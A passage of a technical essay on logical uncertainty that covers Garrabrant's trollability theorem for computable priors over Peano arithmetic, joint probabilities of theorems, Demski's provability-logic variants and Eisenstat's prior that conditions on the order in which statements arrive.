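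The same prior is easy to troll with conditionals. Let A be the sentence expressing PA's consistency. It begins with "for every number", so the prior treats it as a single block with probability 1/2. Conditioning on ten theorems such as "if PA is consistent, then 2 + 2 = 4", each ending in a different arithmetical fact, lowers the odds of A to 1:1024. The informant used the same trick with the coin tosses, but here no report on A will ever come, because PA cannot decide A.

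The reasoner is vulnerable only because it interprets "if" as a logical connective. PA also proves "for every number n, if A then B", where n appears in neither A nor B. The added quantifier doesn't change the meaning, but the reasoner treats the quantified sentence as a single unit, without analysing its parts, and learning it has no effect on this reasoner's belief in A.

### The computability premise

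The proof in *All Mathematicians are Trollable* assumes that an algorithm can test whether P(B given A) is above 1/2. In general, an algorithm can make this comparison only approximately, with a small margin of error. The adversary is then guaranteed a theorem whose probability given A is at most some number slightly above 1/2, such as 5/8. To get below 1/2, it can find a second theorem whose probability given A and the first theorem is also at most 5/8. The conjunction of the two is a single theorem whose probability given A is at most 25/64.

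An uncomputable prior can avoid the impossibility result. If it assigns probability 1 to every theorem, then P(B given A) is 1 for every theorem B, and updating on the conditionals does not change its probabilities.

Escaping the proof requires an uncomputable prior, but not one that could solve the halting problem. *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines* defines the *consistent guessing problem*: given a program, answer "yes" if it outputs "yes" and "no" if it outputs "no", and give either answer if it never halts. Someone with a solution could build a completion of PA one sentence at a time. For each new sentence X, they would write a program that searches for a proof of X or of "not X" from PA and the choices already made, then follow the guess about its output. A prior that is certain of the resulting completion is immune to the adversary. *The Consistent Guessing Problem Is Easier Than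 the Halting Problem* proves that no program can use an arbitrary solution to this problem to work out which programs halt. Evidence is of little use to a prior built this way, however, because it starts out certain about everything.

### How little logic the proof uses

The calculation needs only the laws of probability applied to a four-row truth table for sentences A and B. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation must sum to 1, "A and (if A then B)" must be as probable as "A and B", and "not A and (if A then B)" must be as probable as "not A". The reasoner does not have to understand numbers or quantifiers.

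Knowing more logic does not protect a reasoner with a computable prior, because inseparability holds however much the reasoner knows. Computability also limits how much logic it can know. The axioms of Q, the fragment of arithmetic mentioned earlier, can be combined into a single sentence q. Whenever Q proves X, "if q then X" is a truth of pure logic. Suppose a prior gave every such truth probability 1 and gave q a positive probability. Conditional on q, every theorem of Q would then have probability 1 and every sentence Q refutes would have probability 0. The prior would separate the two sets, so it could not be computable. A computable prior must therefore either give some truths of pure logic a probability below 1 or give q probability 0.

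The adversary also needs little arithmetic. *Pour-El's Landscape* (2023) notes that inseparability holds even for R, a theory weaker than Q, and traces this to work by Raymond Smullyan in 1958. R's axioms cover only sums and products of particular numbers and simple facts about which numbers are different or smaller. An adversary can therefore draw every B from the theorems of R and still move belief as far as it likes.

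### Beliefs that reach zero

Weak non-dogmatism ensures that the reasoner can condition on any theorem, but it permits probability zero for sentences that PA cannot decide. Garrabrant's theorem therefore does not by itself establish a failure to converge. Suppose A is undecidable and the adversary picks a theorem B such that "A and B" has probability zero. Once the adversary reports "if A then B", the reasoner's belief in A is exactly zero, and no later conditioning can raise it, so the belief has converged.

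The gap is large enough for a computable prior to converge on every stream of theorems. The construction starts with a completion of PA, built by going through all sentences in order and accepting each one unless PA and the earlier choices refute it. An algorithm cannot do this directly, because it cannot always determine whether a refutation exists. It can approximate the completion by searching for refutations for s steps at stage s and revising its choices when it finds one. Its choice about each sentence changes only finitely many times, so the completion is limit-computable.

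Let V1, V2, V3 and so on be truth assignments in which Vs uses the stage-s guesses for the first s unanalysed sentences and marks all the others false. Give Vs the weight 2^-s. The resulting prior has these properties:

- It is computable. Checking X in the first n assignments gives P(X) to within 2^-n.
- It is propositionally coherent, because it is a mixture of truth assignments.
- It is weakly non-dogmatic. Every theorem is true in the completion, and therefore in all but finitely many of the assignments.

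Theorems may now arrive in any order, and the adversary may include any number of conditionals among them. Each theorem rules out the assignments that make it false. If some assignments are never ruled out, the probability of each sentence converges to the share of their total weight held by those that make it true. If every assignment is eventually ruled out, the probabilities still converge, because only finitely many assignments disagree with the completion about any given sentence. Once the evidence has ruled those out, the sentence's probability is exactly 0 or 1 and stays there. If the stream eventually contains every theorem, every assignment is eventually ruled out, because each is computable and no computable assignment makes all the theorems true. The probabilities then converge to the completion.

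Garrabrant's theorem still applies to this prior. An adversary can push belief in A below 1% or above 99%, but can reverse direction only finitely many times. Demski later wrote in *An Untrollable Mathematician* that no computable prior on logic can converge to a single coherent distribution when updated on logical statements, but this is false without a stronger condition on the prior.

The prior just described is a good example of what Demski meant by a "really dumb" solution. The order in which the construction went through the sentences determines whether the prior eventually accepts or rejects each undecidable one. If the prior is wrong about a sentence, the theorems will in time reduce the probability of the truth to zero, and no evidence can then raise it.

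*Full* non-dogmatism rules out such priors. It requires every sentence to keep a positive probability unless what the reasoner has learned refutes it by propositional logic. If A is undecidable, no finite set of theorems can contradict either A or "not A", so both keep positive probability forever. The adversary can push belief in A below 1/2, above 1/2, below 1/3, above 2/3, below 1/4, above 3/4, and so on. It can also report one theorem from a complete list after each swing, so that the reasoner eventually learns everything PA proves, but its belief in A still never settles. The impossibility result for settling therefore needs full non-dogmatism, or something close to it.

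### Conditioning on the existence of a proof

Demski was mainly interested in a reasoner that learns "PA proves B" rather than B itself. According to *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, a reasoner should treat a proof from its own theorem-proving program exactly as it would the same proof from another computer. In the usual notation, □B means "PA proves B", and ◇B means "PA does not refute B".

Propositional coherence is too weak for this purpose because it treats □B and B as unrelated, so a reasoner could learn that PA proves B without coming to believe B. The reasoner also needs the principle "if PA proves B, then B", which PA cannot prove in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains, Martin Löb showed that PA proves this conditional only when it already proves B.

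GL, the basic logic of provability, covers what PA can prove about its own proofs, so it lacks the principle too. GLS, a stronger logic, adds the principle for every B. An algorithm can decide what follows in GLS, so a computable prior can conform to all of it. But GLS does not represent quantifiers, so it cannot show that "every x equals itself" and "every y equals itself" are equivalent.

The adversary now reports □(if A then B) for some theorem B. If PA refutes A, then PA proves every conditional that starts from A, so the report was certain to be true. The report therefore multiplies the odds of ◇A by P(□(if A then B) given ◇A). If PA does not refute A, it cannot prove both "if A then X" and "if A then not X", so for any X the probabilities of these two proofs, given ◇A, sum to at most 1. If the factor were at least 3/4 for every theorem, it would be at most 1/4 for every refutable sentence,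 and an algorithm could separate theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. Some theorem therefore gives a factor below 3/4, and a finer comparison gives one close to 1/2. Repeating the step drives the probability of ◇A towards zero. In GLS a true sentence is never refutable, so A is at most as probable as ◇A, and its probability also falls towards zero.

Demski's own proof is slightly different and does not quite work. It needs a theorem B such that ◇B has probability at most 1/2 given ◇A, but one inequality in the proof is reversed. Such a B may not exist, because a reasoner who thinks that PA leaves nearly everything undecided will find ◇B probable for every theorem B. The argument above reaches the same conclusion without this step.

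Because this method conditions on provability, the adversary can lower the reasoner's probability for A only while the reasoner thinks PA might refute A, and raise it only while the reasoner thinks PA might prove A. The method therefore fails against a reasoner who is certain that A is undecidable, whereas Garrabrant's version works on any sentence with a probability between 0 and 1.

Demski's Theorem 2 gets endless oscillation from a sentence X for which □X and □(not X) both stay possible forever. Suppose there were no such sentence. Then, for every X, some finite set of provability facts would rule out either □X or □(not X), and an algorithm could list such facts until one of the two was ruled out. True facts cannot rule out □X if X is a theorem, or □(not X) if X is refutable, so the algorithm would separate theorems from refutable sentences. No algorithm can do this, so such a sentence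 exists, and the adversary can swing belief in it back and forth in the gaps between the ordinary theorems of any stream.

This argument requires an algorithm that can recognise when a possibility has been ruled out, which for Demski means that its probability has reached zero. Approximations alone can never confirm that a probability is exactly zero, but an algorithm can do so for the prior that Demski constructed in *Naturalistic Logical Updates*. That prior draws sentences at random and keeps each one that is consistent in GLS with those already kept. The probability of X is the chance that X is kept, so it is zero exactly when X is inconsistent in GLS, which an algorithm can check. Weak non-dogmatism alone is not enough here either, because the convergent mixture described earlier can also be built from truth assignments that respect GLS.

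Demski soon came to doubt the whole approach, partly because of the trolling theorem. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence* he points out that a reasoner can imagine its future self holding what looks like a proof of B when □B is false, so GLS does not connect belief to the event of finding a proof. He also distinguishes a reasoner's willingness to defer to its future probabilities once it learns them from its ability to work out now how each piece of evidence will change them. A reasoner may have the first without the second, and if so, trusting its future self does not require its future beliefs to match its present conditional probabilities.

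### Sentences that someone eventually proves

*All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers the objection that the result matters little because only undecidable sentences can oscillate forever. If PA proves or refutes A, any complete stream will eventually include a report that settles A, and belief in A will be correct from then on.

But the reasoner can be badly wrong before the report arrives. Suppose it gives a theorem A probability 0.8. The thirteen conditionals described earlier would lower that probability to below 1%, and a longer list to below one in a million. If the reasoner bets at its own odds, it will then accept a cent for a ticket that pays a dollar if someone proves A, and it will lose the dollar when the proof appears. The adversary can use the same method to make the reasoner nearly certain of a refutable sentence.

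The reasoner also cannot work out how long it might have to wait. Suppose an algorithm could compute, for every sentence, a length within which PA would prove or refute the sentence if it ever did. Searching all proofs up to that length would then separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, which no algorithm can do. So no such algorithm exists, and a reasoner that has long been uncertain about A cannot in general tell whether it will eventually find a proof that settles A.

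A natural response is that the reasoner should consider why it is being shown these particular theorems. Demski reports a colleague's comparison with a pit of coloured balls, where a ball drawn at random is better evidence about the mix of colours than one somebody picked out. Sam Eisenstat devised a prior that builds on a related idea by treating the order of the reports as evidence. Without some such change, the problem remains even if no adversary chooses the theorems. Demski's main concern was that mathematicians might be trolling themselves, since a reasoner's own theorem-proving program also produces theorems in some order, and that order could be misleading.

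## Why no computable prior can absorb a whole theory

Garrabrant's adversary studies the reasoner and picks each theorem to suit. But a simpler fact lies behind the result. A computable prior may find each theorem of PA quite likely, yet it gives probability zero to their all being true. That is enough to destroy the guarantee, and the adversary needs no cunning to exploit it. (The arguments below work from the definitions already given. Steps taken from published work carry a name.)

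### The joint probability of all theorems

Let t1, t2, t3 and so on be a list of all the theorems of PA, and let Tn be the conjunction of the first n. Each new theorem can only remove truth assignments, so P(Tn) never rises and therefore tends to a limit. This limit is the *joint probability* of the theorems, written P(all theorems). It is the same for every list, because any finite part of one list is contained in a finite part of any other. Likewise, P(A and all theorems) is the limit of P(A and Tn).

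Statements can have a joint probability of zero even if each one is plausible. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a reasoner who treats the infinitely many axioms of set theory as independent and gives each a 50% chance of being true. They say a good reasoner should give positive probability to every consistent theory whose axioms an algorithm can list. They call this *uniform non-dogmatism* and trace its first formal statement to a 2012 paper by Demski.

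### If the joint probability is positive

After the first n theorems, belief in A is

P(A given Tn) = P(A and Tn) / P(Tn).

As theorems are added to the evidence, the numerator and the denominator of A's conditional probability both converge. If P(all theorems) is above zero, the ratio converges to P(A and all theorems) / P(all theorems), whatever order the theorems are added in. If some theorems are never added, the ratio still converges, because the joint probability of the others is at least P(all theorems) and therefore also above zero.

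A positive joint probability for all the theorems also limits how far an adversary can move the reasoner's belief in A. Whatever finite set of theorems the reasoner has learned, its belief in A is at least P(A and all theorems), and its belief in "not A" is at least P(not A and all theorems). The adversary can therefore move belief in A only within a range of width 1 − P(all theorems). If the joint probability is 0.9, split evenly between A and "not A", belief in A always stays between 0.45 and 0.55.

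Uncomputable priors can absorb a whole theory. Mercier and colleagues build several limit-computable completions of PA from different starting assumptions and mix them with fixed weights. For example, a prior could give 90% of its weight to a mixture of two completions that disagree about A, and the other 10% to a prior that treats each unanalysed sentence as a coin toss. This reasoner starts out only 95% sure that 2 + 2 = 4, so it has something to learn, and its beliefs converge on every stream of theorems.

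### If the joint probability is zero

Suppose instead that P(A and all theorems) is zero, although A itself has a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The adversary reports "if A then t1", "if A then t2", and so on down the list. The first n reports together amount to "if A then Tn", so

new odds of A = old odds of A × P(Tn given A).

The last factor tends to P(A and all theorems) / P(A), which is zero, so belief in A tends to zero too. Garrabrant's halving step requires finding a theorem that the reasoner doubts, but here the adversary can go through the theorems in any order.

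If P(all theorems) is zero, the same method works against both A and "not A", for every A with probability strictly between 0 and 1. P(all theorems) stays zero after conditioning on finitely many theorems, because conditioning only divides it by a positive number. The adversary can therefore switch between targeting A and targeting "not A" as often as it likes, as long as neither has reached probability zero.

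With a fully non-dogmatic prior, beliefs converge on every stream of theorems if and only if the joint probability is positive. If it is zero, some stream makes belief in any given undecidable sentence oscillate forever. For other priors, a positive joint probability is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. The mixture of truth assignments in the previous section has joint probability zero but still converges, because its belief in each undecidable sentence can get stuck at 0 or 1.

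### Why a computable prior always gives zero

Suppose a computable prior P gave the theorems a joint probability c above zero. Since P(Tn) tends to c, there is some n for which P(Tn) is less than 4c/3. For any theorem X,

P(X given Tn) = P(X and Tn) / P(Tn) ≥ c / P(Tn) > 3/4.

If X is refutable, "not X" is a theorem, so P(X given Tn) is below 1/4. Conditioning on the single sentence Tn keeps the prior computable. The tolerant comparison would then return "high" for every theorem and "low" for every refutable sentence. No algorithm can do this, so c must be zero.

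The proof works without identifying which n to use. If a suitable n existed, a program with that number written into it would separate the theorems from the refutable sentences, even if no one could identify the program.

Repeating Garrabrant's step gives a second, quantitative proof. Each theorem found this way has probability at most 5/8 given the ones before it, so thirty of them have a joint probability below one in a million.

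*Deep $\Pi^0_1$ Classes* (Bienvenu and Porter, 2014) also states that every computable measure gives the completions of PA probability zero. The paper derives this from a stronger theorem of Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare, that no algorithm can produce a completion of PA with positive probability, even if it can toss coins. The stronger theorem also covers Solomonoff's uncomputable prior. It does not follow from the fact that PA has no computable completion because, as Bienvenu and Porter point out, an algorithm that tosses a coin for each bit outputs an uncomputable sequence with probability one, even though no deterministic algorithm can output such a sequence.

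A computable prior can be certain of all of PA's axioms, so the obstacle is not that there are infinitely many of them. For example, the prior can put all its probability on a truth assignment that makes every sentence beginning with "for every number" true. PA's basic axioms have this form, and each induction axiom either has it or is a conditional whose conclusion has it, so the assignment makes them all true. It also makes "every number equals zero" true. PA refutes that sentence, but the conflict can't be derived by propositional logic alone.

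The problem comes from adding axioms for the logic of "for every" to PA's axioms. Logicians can write the added axioms so that every theorem of PA follows from the combined list by a single rule, which infers Y from X and "if X then Y". A propositionally coherent reasoner already respects this rule, so if the combined list had positive joint probability, all the theorems would too. Every computable prior therefore gives the combined list probability zero, even though a simple program can check whether any given sentence is on it.

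Mercier and colleagues leave open how a computable prior could learn logic. They suggest a modest requirement, that a reasoner draw simple conclusions from what it has learned. Every propositionally coherent prior already meets this requirement, so it does not prevent the joint probability from being zero.

### One list that defeats every computable prior

A reasoner might try to protect itself by predicting the adversary's theorems. If it is already nearly certain of the next theorem, t, learning "if A then t" hardly changes the odds of A. If its confidence in each successive theorem approached 1 fast enough, the product of all the factors that multiply the odds of A would stay above zero.

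Demski showed in a follow-up post of May 2016 that this cannot work. The product of the first n factors is P(Tn given A), which tends to zero for every computable prior. A single adversary who works through one fixed list of theorems therefore defeats all of these priors. A simple, fast program can generate the list, and the reasoner can have far more computing power than the adversary. Even knowing which sentence comes next does not help the reasoner, because the size of the update depends on how likely the reasoner thinks the sentence is to be true, not on how strongly it expects to hear it.

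According to Demski, anyone who tries to build powerful sequence prediction into such a prior will fail in one of three ways:

- The prior becomes uncomputable.
- Its predictions become too weak to approach certainty on a consistent pattern.
- Its probabilities become incoherent.

Speed can help when the reasoner proves a theorem before the adversary reports it, because the report then leaves nothing to update on. But this protects the reasoner only if it searches for proofs in its own order. If it guesses what the adversary will report next and hurries to prove that first, the adversary still determines the order of its proofs.

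Demski's argument concerns reports of the form "PA proves that if A then y", and its last step has a gap. Demski assumes that the reasoner gives positive probability to all these reports together with "PA does not refute A", and positive probability to A. Demski then treats A and the reports as jointly possible, which does not follow. The conclusion is still correct. Whenever all the reports hold and PA does not refute A, "PA proves that if A then X" is true for every theorem X and false for every refutable X. If a computable prior gave that situation positive probability, the 3/4 argument would again separate theorems from refutable sentences.

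The theorem gives no bound on how long the fixed list takes to cause a failure. Let A be undecidable, and choose two computable truth assignments that both make the first 10^100 theorems on the list true, one with A true and one with A false. Give each a weight of 0.45 and spread the remaining 0.1 over everything else. As long as the reports draw only on those theorems, belief in A stays between 0.45 and 0.55.

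An adversary who tailors theorems to this prior still needs only about a dozen reports to push belief in A below 1%. But those theorems come after the first 10^100 on the list, and the standard way to prove them in PA is to repeat the reasoner's own calculations. Demski had hoped for a prior that only an adversary with more computing power could manipulate. A computable prior can resist the simple adversary over any fixed stretch of the list, but no computable prior can resist it over the whole list.

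### Why this does not contradict the probability-one theorems

The martingale theorem guarantees that a reasoner's beliefs converge with probability one under its own prior. Suppose the reasoner asks in turn whether each theorem is true, and hears "yes" every time. A computable prior assigns this sequence of answers probability zero, so the martingale theorem doesn't guarantee convergence in this case.

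Pushing belief in one direction, however, is consistent with the theorem. Suppose the reasoner asks about "if A then t1", "if A then t2" and so on. If A is false, every answer will be "yes", but if A is true, the reasoner is certain that some answer will be "no", because it is certain that the theorems are not all true. When every answer turns out to be "yes", it concludes that A is false, although A may be true. Its belief still converges, as the theorem predicts.

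To make belief in A oscillate forever, the adversary has to keep switching between reports of the form "if A then t" and "if not A then t", where t is a theorem. Together, the two reports imply t, so any theorem used in both becomes certain. Over the whole stream, the reports establish infinitely many theorems whose joint probability is zero, so the guarantee does not cover the stream.

The reasoner with two coin hypotheses had a similar problem, since its prior gave probability zero to what a fair coin does. Adding the fair coin to its hypotheses would solve that problem, but no added hypothesis can solve it for arithmetic while keeping the prior computable. Bienvenu and Porter prove that no completion of PA is Martin-Löf random relative to any computable measure. The same holds for Kurtz randomness, which is a weaker condition. The assignment of true and false to the sentences of arithmetic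 is one of these completions, so every computable prior gives probability zero to some algorithmically testable pattern in that assignment.

### Bad orders without an adversary

A misleading order can arise without an adversary, though an adversary is its surest source. In *Bayes a kinda sorta masterpost*, nostalgebraist (2017) argued that real reasoners cannot keep track of all the logical relations between their hypotheses. A commenter proposed starting with independent probabilities and conditioning on each relation as one notices it. nostalgebraist tried this on chains such as "if A then B, if B then C", with A, B, C and any further statements each starting at 70%. Belief in the last statement rose to 95% in a chain of three statements and to 99.988% in a chain of ten.

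This happens because the last statement can now be false only if all the others are false too. The size of the effect depends heavily on the statements' starting probabilities. If every statement starts at 50%, a chain of ten raises the last one only to 10/11, or about 91%, and reaching 99% takes a chain of 99.

The commenter replied that this was a problem of selective evidence, and that a Bayesian should give some probability to the informant being biased. nostalgebraist answered that even when reports arrive in a fair order, a reasoner can by chance meet a cluster that all shift its beliefs in the same direction, so the worry was not about a real adversary.

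Suppose the prior that tosses a coin for each unanalysed sentence treats an undecidable sentence A as a single unit. For each of 200 true equations y, such as "2 + 2 = 4", the evidence includes "if A then y" and "if not A then y", and these 400 conditionals arrive in shuffled order. Each one halves or doubles the odds of A. By the end, these changes cancel exactly and belief in A is back at 1/2. But halfway through, the base-2 logarithm of the odds has a standard deviation of about 10, and in more than a third of shuffles the odds are at least 1,000 to 1 in one direction or the other. If such batches keep arriving and keep getting larger, belief in A will almost surely never settle, even though the shuffling favours neither side.

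A reasoner that chooses which proofs to look for can do worse than one that sees proofs in random order. Suppose it sets its theorem prover to work out what follows from a conjecture A. Each result has the form "if A then B", which can lower belief in A but never raise it. Exploring the consequences of "not A" has the opposite effect, so the reasoner's belief in A depends on which of the two it chose to explore. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* asks whether principles for choosing which proofs to look at next could prevent this.

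One candidate is the earlier proposal, from a comment on that post, to follow every "if A then y" with "if not A then y". The commenter expected belief in A to keep fluctuating, but only within a certain range. After n such pairs the reasoner has learned Tn, and the odds of A have changed by the factor P(Tn given A) / P(Tn given not A). Both probabilities tend to zero, which places no constraint on how their ratio behaves.

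For the coin-tossing prior and true equations, the ratio is always 1. But consider a prior that starts with even odds on A and arranges the equations in blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the first block, each equation has probability 1/4 if A is true and 1/2 if A is false. These two probabilities swap with each new block. As the reasoner learns the equations in order, the odds of A go to 1:2, 2:1, 1:8, 32:1 and 1:2048, and after 63 equations they exceed two million to one. This prior is computable and propositionally coherent, yet it oscillates without limit on plain equations in their natural order. Nobody would choose it, but it shows that alternation does not by itself keep belief within a range. A positive joint probability would do so for every order, but no computable prior has one. Without it, belief stays within a range only if the ratio stays within fixed bounds, and whether it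 does depends on both the prior and the order.

### Orders on which beliefs settle

Demski wrote in the follow-up post that nobody yet knew whether any order of proofs allowed convergence. For a computable, fully non-dogmatic prior, such an order always exists, and an informant can compute it.

The informant approximates a completion of PA by the method described in the previous section, making guesses and revising them when it finds a refutation. At stage s, it takes its current guesses about the first s sentences, chosen to be propositionally consistent with the theorem ts and everything reported so far. Let G be the conjunction of these guesses. The informant then reports one theorem:

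ts, and if not G then Tn.

The reasoner chooses n large enough to bring its belief in G above 1 − 2^-s. This is always possible because the prior assigns probability zero to "not G" and all the theorems being true together. The guess about each sentence changes only finitely many times, so belief in every sentence converges to 0 or 1. The reasoner also learns every theorem.

This result offers little reassurance, because the informant decides which completion the reasoner comes to believe and could pick one containing false sentences that PA cannot refute. The reasoner's beliefs settle only because the informant manipulates them consistently. A useful guarantee would have to cover orders of evidence not fitted to the prior, such as those that ordinary proof searches produce.

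It is unknown whether any sensible computable prior has such a guarantee. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski was somewhat hopeful that a prior could converge for a broad class of orders, but thought it unlikely that one could converge for every order within its own range of computational complexity.

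## Conditioning on the order in which statements arrive

In every failure so far, the reasoner conditioned only on the truth of each statement. On hearing "if A then B", it ruled out the cases in which that conditional is false. It ignored that this statement had arrived at this point, when another could have. Demski left open whether some kind of side information could stop the oscillation. In 2018, *An Untrollable Mathematician* showed that each statement's position in the sequence is enough, using a prior devised by Sam Eisenstat.

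### Why the source of a fact matters

In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. A contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the prize is, must then open another door that has no prize behind it. If both of the other doors are empty, he chooses one at random. He opens door 3.

If the contestant conditions on "the prize is not behind door 3", doors 1 and 2 each have probability 1/2. But the contestant also knows that the host chose to open door 3. He would do this half the time if the prize were behind door 1, always if it were behind door 2, and never if it were behind door 3. Conditioning on "the host opened door 3" therefore correctly leaves door 1 at 1/3 and raises door 2 to 2/3.

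The first method raises belief in door 1 from 1/3 to 1/2 whether the host opens door 2 or door 3. The contestant could therefore foresee the rise, but in a martingale the average of the possible later values has to equal the present one. The method fails because "not behind door 2" and "not behind door 3" overlap. Each has probability 2/3, and both are true if the prize is behind door 1. By contrast, the host's two possible actions have probability 1/2 each, and exactly one of them will happen.

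An *arrival event* is the event that the n-th statement received is X. For any n, arrival events exclude one another and cover all the cases, like the host's actions. Bare truths also cover all the cases, because either X or "not X" is always true, but several can be true at once.

The difference can be large when an informant is selective. A commenter replying to nostalgebraist (2017) imagined an adversary who tosses a coin ten times and reveals only the heads. Suppose there are five heads, and the observer initially considered every bias of the coin equally likely. An observer who treats the five reports as an ordinary sample gives the next toss a 6/7 chance of heads. An observer who knows that the adversary reports every head and no tails can infer the five tails, and gives heads a chance of 1/2. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a similar case, in which a clever arguer hired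 to sell a box that may contain a diamond must say only true things but can leave some out. The adversary who reports "if A then B" and withholds B is likewise choosing which theorems to reveal.

Ideally, a reasoner would work out how its informant selects statements. Demski's colleague had used the ball pit to suggest this, but Demski had not yet found a good way to model the selection when writing *All Mathematicians are Trollable*. Eisenstat's prior uses a very crude model that draws statements at random with fixed probabilities.

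### Eisenstat's prior

The prior is easiest to describe as a random process that produces an endless sequence of sentences:

1. Give every sentence a positive *weight*, using a computable rule, so that all the weights sum to 1.
2. Draw a sentence at random according to the weights.
3. If propositional logic shows that it contradicts the sentences already in the sequence, reject it and draw again. Otherwise, add it to the sequence.
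4. Go back to step 2.

The prior probability of X is the chance that X appears anywhere in the sequence. At every stage, at least one of X and "not X" is compatible with the sequence so far. A compatible sentence's chance of coming next is at least its weight, because rejecting other sentences can only raise that chance. So with probability one, either X or "not X" eventually appears, and never both. The full sequence amounts to a truth assignment, which makes the prior propositionally coherent. The prior is also fully non-dogmatic, because any sentence that propositional logic doesn't refute could be drawn first.

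Demski had used random processes of this kind before. Eisenstat's new idea was to treat the sequence as the list of statements the reasoner will receive. If the n-th statement to arrive is X, the reasoner conditions on the event that the n-th sentence in the random sequence is X. The process then generates the rest of the sequence as if it had started with the received statements already in place. The reasoner's belief in any sentence is the chance that this continuation makes it true.

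An algorithm can compute these probabilities because, as *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* points out, the process almost certainly settles any given sentence by a known time. If X and "not X" each have a weight of at least 1%, the chance that neither has appeared after 459 draws is below 1%. The algorithm can go through the possible sequences of that length, leaving out sentences whose weights are too small to matter, and add up the chances of the sequences that contain X. It uses truth tables to find which draws the process would reject, and scales up the chances of the others accordingly. Earlier versions of Demski's prior rejected any sentence that could be proved to contradict the sequence. A search for such a proof might never end, so those priors were only limit-computable.

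Each additional unanalysed sentence doubles the length of a truth table. *Further Progress* also notes that a reasoner who fully enforces propositional consistency can never be uncertain about the answer to a huge truth-table puzzle, whereas real reasoners often are.

Garrabrant's theorem applies to this prior because it is computable, propositionally coherent and non-dogmatic. An adversary could therefore troll a reasoner who held this prior and conditioned only on the truth of the statements. Any protection has to come from conditioning on arrival events.

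### An example with six sentences

Suppose the language contains only A, B, "if A then B" and their negations. The negation of "if A then B" is "A and not B". The table lists the weights and, for each possible first draw, the chance that A comes out true.

| First statement | Weight | Belief in A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 |
| not A | 0.2 | 0 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| not B | 0.2 | 0.5 |
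| if A then B | 0.1 | 0.375 |
| A and not B | 0.1 | 1 |

In the fifth row, "if A then B" is already in place, so the process rejects "A and not B", and drawing the conditional again changes nothing. Four draws of equal weight remain. Drawing A makes A true. Drawing "not A" makes A false, and so does drawing "not B", because of the conditional. Drawing B leaves the probability of A at 0.5. The average of 1, 0, 0 and 0.5 is 0.375.

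The weighted average of these beliefs is 0.5375, which equals the reasoner's belief in A before any statement arrives. The two are equal because exactly one of the six statements must arrive first.

The conditional "if A then B" has a 0.7 chance of being true but only a 0.1 chance of arriving first. The six statements' probabilities of being true add up to 3. Conditioning only on the truth of "if A then B" would lower belief in A to 0.34, slightly lower than conditioning on its arrival does.

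With one conditional the two methods nearly agree, but they come apart as conditionals accumulate. Take ten sentences B1 to B10 in place of B. Let A and "not A" weigh 0.1 each, let each of the Bs and their negations weigh 0.03, and let each conditional "if A then Bi" and its negation weigh 0.01. Suppose all ten conditionals arrive. Write f(k) for the belief in A when k of the Bs are still open, so that f(0) = 1/2. A draw of A makes A true, while "not A" or the negation of an open B makes it false. A draw of an open B leaves one conditional fewer to worry about. Therefore

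f(k) = (0.1 + 0.03k × f(k − 1)) / (0.2 + 0.06k).

Working up from f(0) gives f(10) ≈ 0.21, so belief in A is still above 0.2, whereas in the earlier example ten conditionals took the odds of A from even to 1:1024. The adversary gains very little by splitting the same total weight among more Bs, because belief in A stays above 0.2 however many there are.

### The bounds on belief

Call X *undecided* if neither X nor "not X" follows by propositional logic from the statements received so far. The next statement in the random sequence could then be X, and the chance of this is at least the weight of X. The same is true of "not X". Therefore, as long as X is undecided,

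weight(X) ≤ belief in X ≤ 1 − weight(not X).

(The post mistakenly gives the upper bound as the weight of "not X".) This argument holds regardless of which statements have arrived, how many there were, or who chose them, so no adversary can push belief in an undecided sentence outside these limits.

Garrabrant's proof fails at the step where the adversary reports the conditional. That step relied on "if A then B" being certain to be true if A is false, but the conditional is not certain to arrive at step n, whether A is true or false. In the six-sentence example, its chance of arriving first is about 0.070 if A is true and 0.135 if A is false, so its arrival multiplies the odds of A by about 0.52. Later conditionals can lower the odds further, but all the factors together can never lower belief in A below the weight of A.

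### Convergence in every order

Eisenstat's prior guarantees that beliefs converge for every propositionally consistent stream of statements. This is stronger than keeping beliefs within bounds, since a bounded belief could still swing forever between 0.2 and 0.8. The proof here builds on a simplification from a commenter on *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

If the statements eventually decide X, belief in X becomes 0 or 1 and stays there. Suppose they never do, and let ε be any small positive number. Only finitely many sentences have much weight, so some finite set containing X and "not X" leaves out sentences with a total weight below ε/2 × weight(X). Call the sentences in this set *heavy* and the rest *light*. Now imagine the random process continuing from the statements received so far until it decides X.

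The process will probably decide X without drawing a light sentence. Until X is decided, the process never rejects it, so at each draw the chance of drawing X is more than 2/ε times the chance of drawing any light sentence. The probability that the process draws a light sentence before deciding X is therefore below ε/2, whatever has already arrived.

While the process draws only heavy sentences, the relative chances depend only on which patterns of true and false are still possible for those sentences. With k heavy sentences, there are at most 2^k patterns. New statements can only rule patterns out, so the set of possible patterns stops changing after finitely many statements. Let q be the chance, once the set has stopped changing, that X would come out true if the process drew only heavy sentences. From that point on, the reasoner's belief in X is within ε/2 of q, so any two later beliefs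 differ by less than ε. Since ε can be as small as we like, belief in X has a limit.

Although the method conditions on positions in a sequence, the limit depends only on which statements ever arrive. Two streams with the same statements in different orders eventually rule out the same patterns, so they lead to the same q for every ε and therefore to the same limit. After finitely many statements, order also makes no difference when conditioning on bare truths, since this amounts to conditioning on their conjunction. Eisenstat's prior adds agreement in the limit.

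If the stream eventually includes every theorem of PA, each theorem ends up with probability 1, and the limit is a probability distribution over completions of PA. The bounds still hold in the limit, so every undecidable sentence and its negation keep positive probability. The convergent mixture of truth assignments described earlier lacks this property because it eventually accepts or rejects each undecidable sentence permanently.

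This is the strongest of the guarantees distinguished earlier because it covers every stream, not just a set of streams with probability one. The reasoner's beliefs converge even on streams that contain only theorems, to which it gives probability zero because it is certain that each sentence or its negation will eventually arrive.

However, no algorithm can compute how long convergence will take. Suppose one program lists the theorems of PA, and another computes how many of them the reasoner must condition on before the probability it assigns to a given sentence is within a given distance of the limit. Together, the two programs would compute the limit, which is impossible because the limit is certain of every theorem of PA and no computable prior can be.

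### Combining arrival events brings the problem back

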